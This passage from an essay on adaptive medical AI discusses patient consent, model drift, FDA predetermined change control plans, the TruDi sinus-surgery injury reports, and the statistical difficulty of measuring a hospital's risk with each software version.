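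The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several replies in October 2024. Mitchell (2024), in *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine*, summarises one by Anthony Weiss, chief medical officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Weiss agrees that ordinary device approval suits these systems poorly, because learning makes them different from what the regulator approved. He would treat them as learning healthcare providers and supervise them as senior doctors supervise trainees, who are also fallible, biased and constantly adapting.

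The comparison with medical trainees is an attractive answer to Sparrow and colleagues, because trainees learn from patients for the benefit of later patients and nobody classes their training as research. But a supervisor can ask a trainee to explain a change of approach, while update opacity may make a model's changes impossible to explain. A trainee's mistakes are also limited to that trainee's patients, whereas a model may repeat a newly learned error on every patient until someone notices. The analogy also does not make disclosure unnecessary, since courts already consider whether trainees perform part of an operation.

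Other replies address the classification itself. Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS*, consider whether medical adaptive machine learning systems (MAMLS) are research, quality improvement or both. *Adaptive Machine Learning as Research* (2024) considers whether classifying them as research suits the problem it is meant to solve. Rhodes, Darrow and colleagues (2024), in *A Bioethics Assessment of Continuous Learning in Medicine and AI*, discuss continuous learning in both machines and medicine. *Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine* (2024) focuses on the period after authorisation.

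Research status would add protections that ordinary consent lacks. An independent ethics board would review the system's learning and judge its risk before any patient took part, which would help address Spector-Bagdady and London's concern that hospitals will use consent to excuse unsafe AI. Patients would normally give written consent after hearing that part of the activity was research and that their data would improve a product for others. They could decline or withdraw without losing care they were otherwise entitled to, and researchers would have to tell them about significant new findings where appropriate.

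The standard of disclosure could also rise. According to Bioethics Today's *AJOB Volume 12 Issue 10*, US federal rules have required a reasonable-person standard for research consent since 2018. In states that keep the professional standard for treatment, a patient in research covered by those rules would be entitled to the information a reasonable person would want.

But counting the system's use as research does not guarantee that anyone will ask for her consent. Sparrow and colleagues allow that ethics boards might accept oral consent, treat consent to the clinical use as covering the research, or waive consent. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial of an AI warning system at four South Korean hospitals, whose ethics boards all waived individual consent. The investigators had argued that the system posed minimal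 risk because doctors could ignore its advice, that patients would still get standard care, and that asking every inpatient was impracticable. Those reasons would be much weaker for adaptive radiotherapy, because the software shapes the dose and every patient already meets with a doctor to sign a consent form.

*Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* notes that people may fear becoming research subjects during routine examinations, and suggests it is important for them to know when a system is locked. *Genomic testing in healthcare* warns against making detailed consent the only way to show respect. Drawing on Kass and Faden, it also asks hospitals to involve patients in decisions about what to learn, be open about the learning, and make sure the results improve care.

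Research ethics would also restrict how makers design these systems. When copies at many hospitals learn together, the shared model may get worse for some of the people who helped to train it. Sparrow and colleagues think it would be very hard to justify asking patients to accept risks and burdens for learning that is likely to give people like them worse treatment. They suggest, as one solution, letting a limited number of devices learn under research rules and then releasing the results to the rest. The release would be a new version for those other devices, and doctors would still have to decide what to tell patients who were halfway through a course of treatment.

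## How far an AI system's risk varies between versions and hospitals

A general warning about AI gives a patient nearly all the information she needs if an update or a change of hospital barely alters the risk of her treatment. But if either can double the risk, her doctor has much more reason to describe the particular version and the hospital's experience with it. Researchers have found that the accuracy of medical AI can change a great deal. However, much of their evidence concerns software that reads X-rays or predicts illness, and a fall in accuracy does not always lead to more injuries.

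### Drift without an update

A system can get worse even when its software doesn't change. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a consensus paper from an expert group that met under the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, distinguishes three kinds of drift. In its notation, X stands for a model's inputs, such as a scan or the patient's age, y for the outcome it is used to predict, and P for how often each value occurs. The radiotherapy examples in the table are extrapolations.

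| Kind of drift | What changes | Medical example | Possible equivalent in radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate drift | The inputs, P(X) | New scanner software alters the brightness of mammograms | The hospital replaces the scanner that supplies images to the outlining software |
| Target drift | How often each outcome occurs, P(y) | Pneumonia becomes more common during a pandemic | More patients arrive with advanced tumours after a break in screening |
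| Concept drift | The outcome that goes with a given input, P(y given X) | Doctors adopt a new blood-sugar threshold for diagnosing diabetes | New guidelines extend the target area, so the same scan now needs a different outline |

The mammogram example is a real case. In a retrospective study of an AI system for breast screening, De Vries and colleagues found that a small software update to the X-ray equipment had tripled the AI's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests. Nobody had changed the AI, but its recall threshold suited the old images and the new ones needed a different threshold. A hospital that watched only for new versions of the AI would have missed this change, and a consent policy that applied only to updates to the AI would not have covered it.

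Rotalinti and colleagues define covariate drift to include differences between places as well as changes over time, so a hospital can also have it from its first day with a product. Its patients may be older than those in the training data, or its scanner may come from another manufacturer.

Target drift probably matters less for treatment delivery than for prediction. A model trained on patients among whom 5% had a disease will tend to underestimate the risk in a population where 15% have it. Outlining software does not have to estimate how common an organ or a disease is. Concept drift is a more serious problem for this software because hospitals can disagree about the correct outline. Models that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, have performed poorly at hospitals that define sepsis differently from the hospital that supplied the training data. Outlining software could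 also perform poorly if radiation oncologists at two hospitals drew the same target differently.

Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift might take five to ten years, while abrupt drift can appear within days or weeks. Gradual drift would hardly affect a man having six weeks of radiotherapy, though it could make a complication rate from ten years ago a poor guide to his risk. Abrupt drift could affect him halfway through treatment. A sepsis model can cause drift by working well, since doctors who act on its warnings change both the patients' readings and their outcomes. Several kinds of drift can happen at once, so it is often hard to identify the cause of a decline, and working out how much each cause contributes remains an unsolved problem.

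### The same model at another hospital

The usual measure of how well a model separates sick patients from healthy ones is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

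In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on X-rays. The models' AUC fell by as much as 0.18 when they were tested at new sites. With a loss of that size, a model that started at 0.90 would fall to 0.72. It would then rank a patient without a collapsed lung above one with it in 28 of every 100 such pairs, instead of 10.

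Retraining on data from the new site recovered up to 0.23, more than the largest loss, which suggests that at least one retrained model suited its new site better than the original model had suited its own. But retraining also made performance at the original site significantly worse. Wu and colleagues present this as a single example that challenges the practice of authorising one model for every hospital.

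The example is good evidence that moving a model between hospitals can matter a lot, but it doesn't show how much a move usually matters, because 0.18 and 0.23 are the largest changes and come from one diagnostic task. The AUC also measures only how well a model ranks patients. A model could rank mammograms just as well as before and still flag three times as many women for recall because its threshold no longer fits. For outlining software, hospitals need other measures, such as how closely the software's outline of the rectum matches an expert's.

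Local retraining makes copies of a system differ, but it may also make their risks more alike. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of the same outlining software, but the risk is higher at one because the software works badly with its scanner. If the maker tuned that hospital's copy to its scanner, the risks at the two hospitals might be nearly equal, even though the copies would now differ. A patient choosing between the hospitals therefore learns little about their relative risks from hearing that they use the same version.

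Federated learning keeps hospitals' copies of a model the same. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' data and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The server combines the changes, often by averaging them, and sends the new model to every hospital to start the next cycle. If all the hospitals install each release on the same day, they always run the same version, and the maker has one model to test instead of hundreds.

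This has several drawbacks. An average usually gives more weight to hospitals with more patients, so a hospital that supplies 200 of 10,000 patients might have only 2% of the influence on the result. If its patients are unusual, the shared model could serve them worse than one tuned to them, as Hatherley and Sparrow feared. The pneumothorax results make that fear more plausible, since adapting a model to one site made it worse at another. A bad round of training would also reach every hospital at once, while a mistake in local tuning affects only one. And because no one can examine all the records together, it may be hard to find out which data caused a fault.

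Federated learning would also leave the differences in hospitals' scanners and staff untouched.

### What retraining gains and loses

When a maker retrains a model, it often tests the new version on newer patients too. A better score may then mean that the model has improved, or only that the new patients are easier cases. In *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026), Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues at the FDA propose three measures to separate these effects. They call a model "adaptive" if its maker retrains it in distinct steps, each producing a new version that stays fixed until the next.

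- Learning is the new version's score on the current patients minus the old version's score on the same patients.
- Potential is the old version's score on the earlier patients minus its score on the current ones. It measures how much harder the current patients are for the old version.
- Retention is a weighted average of the new version's scores on all the earlier groups of patients, with recent groups counting most.

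The change in the headline score equals learning minus potential. Suppose the old version scored 0.85 on last year's patients but only 0.75 on this year's, and the new version scores 0.84 on this year's. Potential is the old version's drop of 0.10, and learning is the new version's gain of 0.09 over the old one on this year's patients. The headline score falls by 0.01, which makes the update look slightly harmful even though it made up nearly all of a large loss. If the new version scored only 0.70 on last year's patients, though, it would be much less accurate than the old one for patients like them, which would be dangerous if the hospital still treated such patients.

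Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on a model that classifies X-rays, using images from two repositories and two types of X-ray equipment to simulate changes in the patient population. At each of five stages, they trained the model on 1,050 patients and tested it on 300, and they repeated each experiment 25 times. When the population changed gradually, the model learned to classify the new patients' X-rays and still did well on those of earlier patients.

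In another experiment, the researchers froze all but the last layer of the model after its initial training. Retention stayed fairly stable, but the score on current patients gradually declined because the model could not adapt enough. Makers who limit updates to keep a system behaving as clinicians expect could have the same problem.

When the population changed faster, with two new groups arriving one after the other, the scores rose unevenly. The model did best at the stage when its test patients were easiest, so an observer who saw only the score would have overestimated how much the update helped. The experiments show that retraining does not always erase earlier learning, but Burgon and colleagues designed the changes themselves, so the results provide little evidence of how fast real hospitals change.

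*An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) uses real records to compare ways of retraining a model that predicts which weeks young people with type 1 diabetes will have dangerously high blood sugar. The records contain about 11,300 weekly observations from 496 participants under 20, in four datasets. The researchers divided each dataset into six periods and retrained the model as if time were passing, using either all the past data, a random sample of it, or only the latest period. They also left one model unchanged.

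Retraining on all the past data raised the average AUC to 0.64–0.65, from 0.59–0.62 without retraining. Retraining on only the latest period gave 0.60–0.61, about the same as without retraining. So if a maker says it has retrained a model on recent data, the hospital still doesn't know whether the new version is better.

Predictions for individual patients also changed in ways the average did not show. From one retraining to the next, up to 7% of predictions switched between high risk and low risk. Any two models that performed almost equally well disagreed on roughly 20–32% of predictions. An update can therefore change which patients a system gets wrong without changing its overall accuracy.

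If nobody can tell beforehand which patients will do worse under the new version, each patient faces the same risk as before, so the change matters less for consent. It matters more if the errors move towards an identifiable group. In the diabetes study, predictions flipped often for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, but the study was so small that this gap could amount to about four or five people. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that training on the latest data alone consistently widened gaps between groups, but their averages are more mixed. Between boys and girls, that strategy produced the smallest difference in how often the model caught high-risk weeks.

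The model was also weak, with an AUC of 0.65, not far above guessing. A weak model may have many borderline cases whose predictions change easily, so a good outlining system might be more stable. The most useful finding for hospitals is that versions with similar overall scores can give different results for particular patients, so someone has to check for these differences.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

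How much a system's risk can vary between versions also depends on which changes its maker is allowed to make. In the United States, a maker must normally file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get permission for some of these changes when it applies to sell the device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* traces the authority for such plans to the device reforms Congress passed in 2022.

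The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance explains these parts in more detail. For outlining software, a plan might work like this:

1. The maker describes a specific change, such as retraining the model on more patients with metal hip implants.
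2. It sets out how it will collect the data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It also fixes a pass mark, for example that the outlines must improve for patients with implants and get no worse for anyone else. The test patients should generally come from hospitals that did not supply the training data.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks, including the chance that the new version will draw some other organ less accurately.
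4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If the maker later follows the plan and the new version passes, it can release that version without another submission.

If the new version fails the test, the maker cannot release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and if the maker departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell.

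A plan limits how far a system can decline, but it doesn't keep the risk constant. Much depends on which version a new one has to match. Suppose the original version outlines the rectum acceptably in 90% of patients, the second in 95% and the third in 91%. The third passes if it only has to match the original, although it is worse than the version it replaces. The maker of Fibresolve, an AI tool for diagnosing lung disease, was stricter. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, its retrained version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, and the team also checked that it was no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

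The FDA wants each plan to state whether changes are made automatically by the software or by people, whether all copies change together, and how often updates will come. These points remain in the current guidance, according to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). If copies may differ between hospitals, the maker has to describe the local conditions that justify the differences. Two hospitals could therefore run different variants of a system under one authorisation.

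The guidance also recommends that the label tell users that the device has a plan for updates, and that these may change its performance, inputs or use. When the maker releases an update, it should describe the changes and summarise the device's current performance. A radiotherapy department could use this information to decide what to tell its patients, but the FDA addresses its advice to makers and users, and does not require anyone to pass the information on to patients.

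Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2026), Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues examined AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of the 794 devices, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). About three quarters of the plans publicly reported how the maker would notify users of changes. Of these, 70% relied on the label or instructions, which busy clinicians may not reread, and only 30% included direct correspondence.

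*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, when 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) had a plan. The two counts were evidently based on different lists of devices, but in both, most devices had no plan.

Actual retraining may be rarer still. In 2024, Wu and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of FDA-authorised AI devices reported an update that involved retraining on new data, while nearly a quarter reported new functions or marketing claims. The figure for retraining excludes unreported cases, and makers have had more time to use their plans since then. Still, it suggests that many updates change what a product does without retraining its model. New functions can also bring new risks, so a hospital shouldn't assume that an update is harmless because the model is the same.

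A treatment device that learned continuously in the clinic would need more than a plan for occasional updates. The FDA will consider plans for automatic changes, and suggests that makers set firm limits on how far the software can change itself. The SAGES white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* predicts that such plans will be useful for surgical products that learn continuously. But a plan does not give a device blanket permission to learn by itself, as *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* points out.

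AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper on supervising medical AI after release. The AI in Ethos and in Medtronic's cranial software is also locked. US rules would allow a treatment device to learn continuously if the FDA authorised it to, but the AI used in a patient's surgery or radiotherapy in 2026 will normally change only when the maker releases a new version.

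These safeguards depend on people at the FDA who can judge whether a maker's tests are good enough. Burgon and colleagues work in the division that has supplied much of this expertise. About 15 of the division's roughly 40 AI scientists left or lost their jobs in early 2025, according to a Reuters report republished by Tuoi Tre News. Former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had since nearly doubled. The US health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting.

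### From software errors to injuries

Wu and colleagues studied diagnosis, Bilionis and colleagues studied prediction, and Burgon and colleagues ran simulations. None measured harm to patients or studied surgery or radiotherapy. In treatment delivery, the effect of a worse software version depends heavily on what happens after it makes a mistake.

Suppose outlining software makes a serious error in 10% of sessions and staff correct 90% of those errors. A bad outline then affects the treatment in 1% of sessions. If a new version makes serious errors in 15% of sessions and staff still correct 90% of them, the figure rises to 1.5%. But at a hospital where staff correct only 70% of the errors, a bad outline affects the treatment in 3% of sessions even with the old version. With these invented numbers, the hospital affects the risk more than the version does.

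The share of errors that staff catch may also change with the software. At Essen, the accuracy of the final outline depended strongly on the accuracy of the AI's draft, so a worse version might produce more errors and leave staff less able to correct them. But staff who know that a version is new may check it more closely for the first few weeks.

The harm from an uncorrected error depends on the treatment. One bad session out of 30 affects only about a thirtieth of a patient's radiation dose, although the harm could build up if the software missed the same loop of bowel every day. A surgeon who relies on a wrong position near a major artery may have no chance to make up for the error. The same loss of accuracy could therefore be material to a surgical patient but not to a radiotherapy patient.

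### The TruDi reports

TruDi, the navigation system for sinus surgery, is a rare case in which the public can compare reports from before and after a maker added AI. TruDi had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced the new software in 2021. In those years, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, according to the Reuters investigation of February 2026, the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, including at least ten injuries.

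Two of the injured patients are suing in Texas. Erin Ralph had sinus surgery in Fort Worth in June 2022, a type of operation in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon and that an injury to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain, led to a blood clot. She had a stroke, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later she was still in therapy and found it hard to walk without a brace. Her lawyer told a judge that, according to the surgeon's records, the surgeon did not realise he was near the artery. Reuters could not see the records, which are under a court order.

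Donna Fernihough had the same kind of operation with the same surgeon in May 2023. According to her lawsuit, one of her carotid arteries "blew" and she had a stroke that day. The suit alleges that Acclarent's president wanted to add AI partly as a marketing tool, and that the company lowered its safety standards to hurry the product out and aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. It also says the surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, had warned the company about unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether he had. His lawyer said he could not comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

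One of the suits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before AI was added. If that is true, the version of the software was material to these patients, because each could have asked for an operation with other equipment or none. Acclarent denies the claims in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries. Both cases were ongoing when Reuters published its investigation.

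The number of reports a year rose roughly ninefold, from fewer than three (eight in about three years) to about 24 (at least 100 in a little over four years). Calculating a rate per operation would require knowing how many operations surgeons did with TruDi in each period. If they used it nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation did not change, but if they used it only twice as often, that number rose more than fourfold. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one event and none about others, and surgeons may have become more willing to report problems once they knew that the software was new.

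Even a reliable rate would leave the cause unclear. Surgeons can injure a carotid artery in sinus surgery without any navigation system. The lawsuits concern one surgeon, so investigators can't use them to separate the software's effect from that of his technique or how his team set up the equipment. An update may also change parts of a product that have nothing to do with AI. To find the cause, investigators would need records of where the screen showed the instrument and where it actually was, and a comparison with similar operations that used the earlier version. Until they have these, the reports are a good reason to investigate TruDi, and perhaps for surgeons to tell patients that the question is open, but not to tell them that the AI made the operation nine times as dangerous.

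The same limits apply to the FDA's reports on other AI products. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the agency's AI list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of those problems may have been unrelated to a learned model, and some of the other reports may describe AI errors that nobody recognised.

Recalls are somewhat better evidence of a fault, because someone has decided that the product needs correction. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had 182 recalls in total, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which Reuters puts at about twice the rate for all devices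 authorised under similar rules. Hospitals therefore have reason to be careful with a new product, and perhaps with a heavily revised version, though the study did not count injuries.

Slow drift may not appear in either kind of record. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation, because it is not an event that anyone has to report. If outlining software got slightly worse each year and staff corrected a few more outlines each month, the FDA might never receive a report.

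## Whether a hospital can state the risk of its own version

A patient might reasonably ask what the risk is at her own hospital with the version of the system that will be used to treat her. Her doctor can answer only if somebody knows it. If a hospital does 300 procedures a year with an AI-guided system and the maker releases a new version every six months, the hospital treats about 150 patients with each version.

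### What 150 patients can show

Suppose none of the 150 suffers a serious injury. The risk could still be well above zero. If it were 1%, there would be about a 22% chance of no serious injuries in 150 procedures. Statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound, which here is the risk at which that chance would be only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^150 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 2%.

The shortcut is the "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of patients, here 3/150 = 2%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30.

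The 2% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true risk might be 0.1%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an event nobody has observed look more frequent than it is. A doctor who told patients "the risk is 2%" would be misusing the rule. The limit also rises quickly as the group gets smaller. If 30 of the 150 patients had had earlier pelvic surgery, the limit for them would be about 10%.

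A count of zero also means little if the hospital did not look carefully or for long enough. Some radiation damage to the bowel appears months or years after treatment, and by then the hospital may have updated the system several times.

Comparing two versions takes far more patients. Suppose complications follow 2% of procedures with the old version and 3% with the new one. Among 150 patients on each, the hospital would expect 3 complications and then 4 or 5, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. The standard formula for the number of patients needed on each version is:

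n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size, known as 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, small differences need very large samples. At 300 procedures a year, the hospital would need nearly 13 years per version to reach 3,800 patients, but it uses each version for six months.

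With 150 patients on each version, the hospital could reliably detect a rise from 2% only if the new rate were above 9%. Knowing the old rate precisely, for example from national records, would help, but the hospital would still need about 1,750 patients on the new version, or almost six years of cases.

Surgeons have the same problem when they compare hospitals. De Graaff, Hendriks and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing quality of hepato-pancreato-biliary surgery*, calculated how bad a Dutch hospital's results would have to be to stand out from the national average. After one type of major pancreatic operation, 2.7% of patients died. A hospital with 200 such operations would stand out only if its death rate were 4.2 percentage points higher, or more than two and a half times the average. Major complications, which followed 36% of these operations, were more useful because a hospital would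 stand out if its rate were 9.7 points higher, or about a quarter above the average.

In *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (2016), Harrison, Drake and colleagues found that British surgeons did a median of 55 colon cancer operations in three years. That gave only about a 20% chance of detecting a surgeon whose patients died at three times the national rate. They concluded that results within the expected range are not reliable evidence of acceptable performance. A software version's clean record is likewise not reliable evidence that the version performs acceptably.

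Harrison and colleagues recommend following results case by case. In one method, the hospital keeps a running count of how many more complications have occurred than it expected. If it expects 2%, each procedure without a complication lowers the count by 0.02 and each complication raises it by 0.98. Six complications in the first 75 patients would bring the count to 4.5, and the hospital could stop using the version and investigate. This would reveal a large increase in risk early, but a rise from 2% to 3% would still take years to detect.

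### Pooling hospitals and versions

If 26 hospitals of this size used the same version, they would treat about 3,900 patients with it in six months. That would be enough to detect a rise from 2% to 3%, provided they had treated as many with the previous version. But they would get the answer just as the next version arrived. A hundred hospitals would have enough patients in under seven weeks, though they would still have to wait for complications to appear.

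Pooling can hide differences between sites. Suppose a new version doubles the risk at one hospital, from 2% to 4%, because it works badly with that hospital's scanner, and leaves the risk unchanged at the other 25. The pooled rate would rise only to about 2.1%, so doctors at the affected hospital would give their patients a figure that was about half their actual risk. Analysts could examine each hospital separately, but each analysis would again include only 150 patients.

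Hospitals would also have to record the version and equipment used for each patient, define complications the same way, and allow for some hospitals treating sicker patients. Existing incident reports are a poor substitute. According to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, they are probably insufficient for monitoring AI because people report so few problems with medical devices.

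A hospital can also pool its own patients across versions. If it had treated 1,500 patients in five years without a serious injury, the upper bound would fall to 0.2%. This figure is much more useful, but it depends on all ten versions having been alike in the ways that affect safety. That is plausible if the updates fixed minor bugs, but much less so if one replaced the planning engine. The hospital therefore needs evidence that the new version behaves like the old one, and it can collect some of this evidence without waiting for injuries.

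### What a hospital can measure sooner

In surgical navigation, tracking error is the distance between the instrument's real position and its position on the screen. Staff can measure it by touching known points on a model head. Suppose the error averages 1.5 mm, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 mm. About 16 measurements with each version would be enough to detect a rise to 2 mm, with the same 80% power. So few are enough because every measurement gives the size of the error, whereas most patients' outcomes show only that nothing went wrong. But a model head has no soft tissue that shifts during surgery, and an extra half-millimetre may be dangerous beside an artery even if it is harmless in an open cavity.

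For outlining software, the hospital can measure contour agreement, which is how closely the software's outline matches an expert's. A common score, the Dice coefficient, is twice the volume the two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. If the software and the expert each outline a rectum as 60 cubic centimetres and the outlines share 54, the score is 2 × 54/120 = 0.9. The score would be the same whether the software missed a thin layer all around the rectum or a single lump next to the tumour, where the dose is highest.

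The difference in dose reflects the effect on the patient more closely than the difference in outlines does, because a small outlining error near the tumour may matter much more than a large one far from the beam. To measure it, staff take the plan made from the software's outlines and calculate the dose the organs would receive if the expert's outlines were right. A higher dose does not necessarily injure the patient, so to estimate the extra risk, the hospital also needs data on how often earlier patients were injured at different doses. It also has to add up the dose differences over the whole course of treatment.

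Hospitals can also count how often clinicians override the system. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among the warning signs of trouble. But an unchanged override rate can hide a rise in missed errors. Suppose, as before, that the old version draws a bad outline in 10% of sessions and the new one in 15%. If staff correct 90% of the old version's errors, they override it in 9% of sessions and miss errors in 1%. If they come to trust the new version and correct only 60% of its errors, they still override it in 9% of sessions but miss errors in 6%.

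To find errors that staff missed, someone has to check the outlines they accepted. *Autonomous reporting* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has classified as normal. A radiotherapy department could similarly ask an expert to outline a random sample of scans without seeing the software's outlines.

Checking whether the scans themselves have changed is quicker still. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) distinguishes this from testing performance. A hospital can compare this month's scans with last year's straight away, but to test performance it needs correct answers, which are often late, expensive or unavailable. A new scanner setting could therefore trigger a warning within days, although the warning alone would not show whether the outlines had become worse.

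Patients' outcomes can also be misleading when clinicians act on the AI's estimates. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a warning system that estimates a patient's chance of septic shock under standard care. If doctors give antibiotics to a patient with a high estimate and she stays well, nobody knows whether the estimate was wrong or the antibiotics worked. Untreated patients mostly have low estimates, and simply tracking the error rate among them can significantly delay the discovery of a decline in the system's performance. Comparing patients with similar estimates can avoid the problem, but only under certain assumptions about how doctors choose whom to treat.

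Staff who redraw the software's bad outlines create a similar difficulty, because the injury rate then reflects both the software and the staff. The patient cares about this combined risk, but a hospital that wants to judge the new version separately has to examine the software's outlines before staff correct them.

All these measurements can alert a hospital to a change long before injuries would, but they can't be used alone to calculate a patient's risk. That would require studies linking the size of an error to the chance of harm once staff have made their usual checks. Such studies would also need thousands of patients, but their results could be used for many later versions.

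### One scan, two outlines

Staff may detect a change but be unable to explain it. Hatherley (2025) named this problem "update opacity" in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*.

Suppose staff run the same scan of the woman with cervical cancer through the old and new versions of the outlining software. The old version ends the outline of her rectum at a fold in the bowel, while the new one continues it for another two centimetres. Staff can see that the outlines differ, but not why the new one extends further or whether the same thing will happen with the next patient. Software that highlights the parts of the scan that most influenced the new outline would not solve this, because it explains only one version.

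Hatherley describes a diagnostic system that gives different diagnoses to two patients who are alike in every relevant respect, one seen before an update and the other after. The doctor cannot assume that the later diagnosis is right just because the software is newer. Radiotherapy staff are in a better position because they can look at the scan and decide for themselves where the rectum ends. Dose plans are harder to judge. If the new version's plan spares the bladder more and the rectum less than the old version's, and both plans meet the clinical limits, the scan does not show which is better.

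Hatherley cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which updates to an AI system disrupted people's sense of when to trust it and sharply reduced their performance with it. He says performance recovers as users learn how the new version behaves, and recovery may take longer if they don't understand what changed. The first weeks after an update may therefore be riskier even if the new version is more accurate.

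Doctors change their minds too, but Hatherley replies that, like the trainees discussed earlier, they can give reasons and each affects fewer patients than an AI system does. The difference in patient numbers is more convincing, because people do not always describe their own judgements accurately.

He considers three remedies designed for the problem. The first is a "bi-factual" explanation, which would tell staff why the old and new versions gave different answers in similar cases. Researchers have done little to develop these. The explanations would probably only approximate what changed inside the model, so a plausible but wrong one could make staff overconfident. For outlining software, staff would probably learn more from seeing both versions' outlines side by side on 50 scans.

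Makers could also issue an "update card" with each release, covering changes in performance, training data, known limitations and bias. Hatherley objects that this would be impractical for a system that changes every other day, and that general information may not help with a particular case. The first objection hardly applies to locked products with two releases a year, and the strength of the second depends on how detailed the card is.

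In *Model ChangeLists*, Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) tried to produce more detailed reports for six commercial AI services that label images or answer questions. They used software to search for groups of similar cases on which two versions performed differently, checked samples by hand, and put the results in a searchable list. They found 63 instances in which an update improved performance overall but worsened it for a particular group. For example, Google's image service became 17.7 percentage points less accurate at identifying people in black-and-white pictures. These were not medical products, but makers of outlining software could use the same approach to look for organs or types of patient that a new version handles worse.

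The third remedy is to make each new version agree with the old one where the old one was right. The compatibility score measures this as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose the old version outlines 90 of 100 test scans acceptably. The new one gets 93 right, including 85 of those 90, so its score is 85/90, or about 94%. It is more accurate overall but fails on five scans that staff would have expected it to handle. A score of 100% would mean that the new version handles every test scan the old one did.

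A high score means giving up some improvement. It also depends on someone deciding which outlines are correct, which is difficult when experts disagree. Even so, this remedy would protect patients most during the first weeks after an update, because staff could keep relying on what they had learned. An update card is more useful for consent, since a doctor can tell patients what it contains. Until such remedies improve, Hatherley thinks it may often be best to choose models simple enough for people to understand. That may be practical for predicting risk from a few measurements, but probably less so for outlining organs on a scan.

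### Where the information stops

The people who know most about a version are usually far from the patient. The table follows the information from the maker to her.

| Who | What they are likely to know | What may go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Training data, test results and known faults of each version | Trade secrets, results for small groups, changes it considers minor |
| Regulator | Evidence for the authorised version and any plan for later changes | Details that are commercially confidential |
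| Hospital | Version, installation date, release notes, its own tests and incidents | Notices that reach technical staff but not the doctors who obtain consent |
| Clinician | How the system behaves in daily use | Changes that the doctor never heard about or did not think worth mentioning |
| Patient | What the doctor and the consent form have told her | Later symptoms that nobody connects with a particular version |

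The FDA expects a maker with an authorised change control plan to document planned changes in its own quality system, so the agency may know less about the current version than the maker. Estimating the risk also requires information from patients after treatment. If a woman develops bowel damage two years later and sees a doctor elsewhere, the hospital that treated her may never count it.

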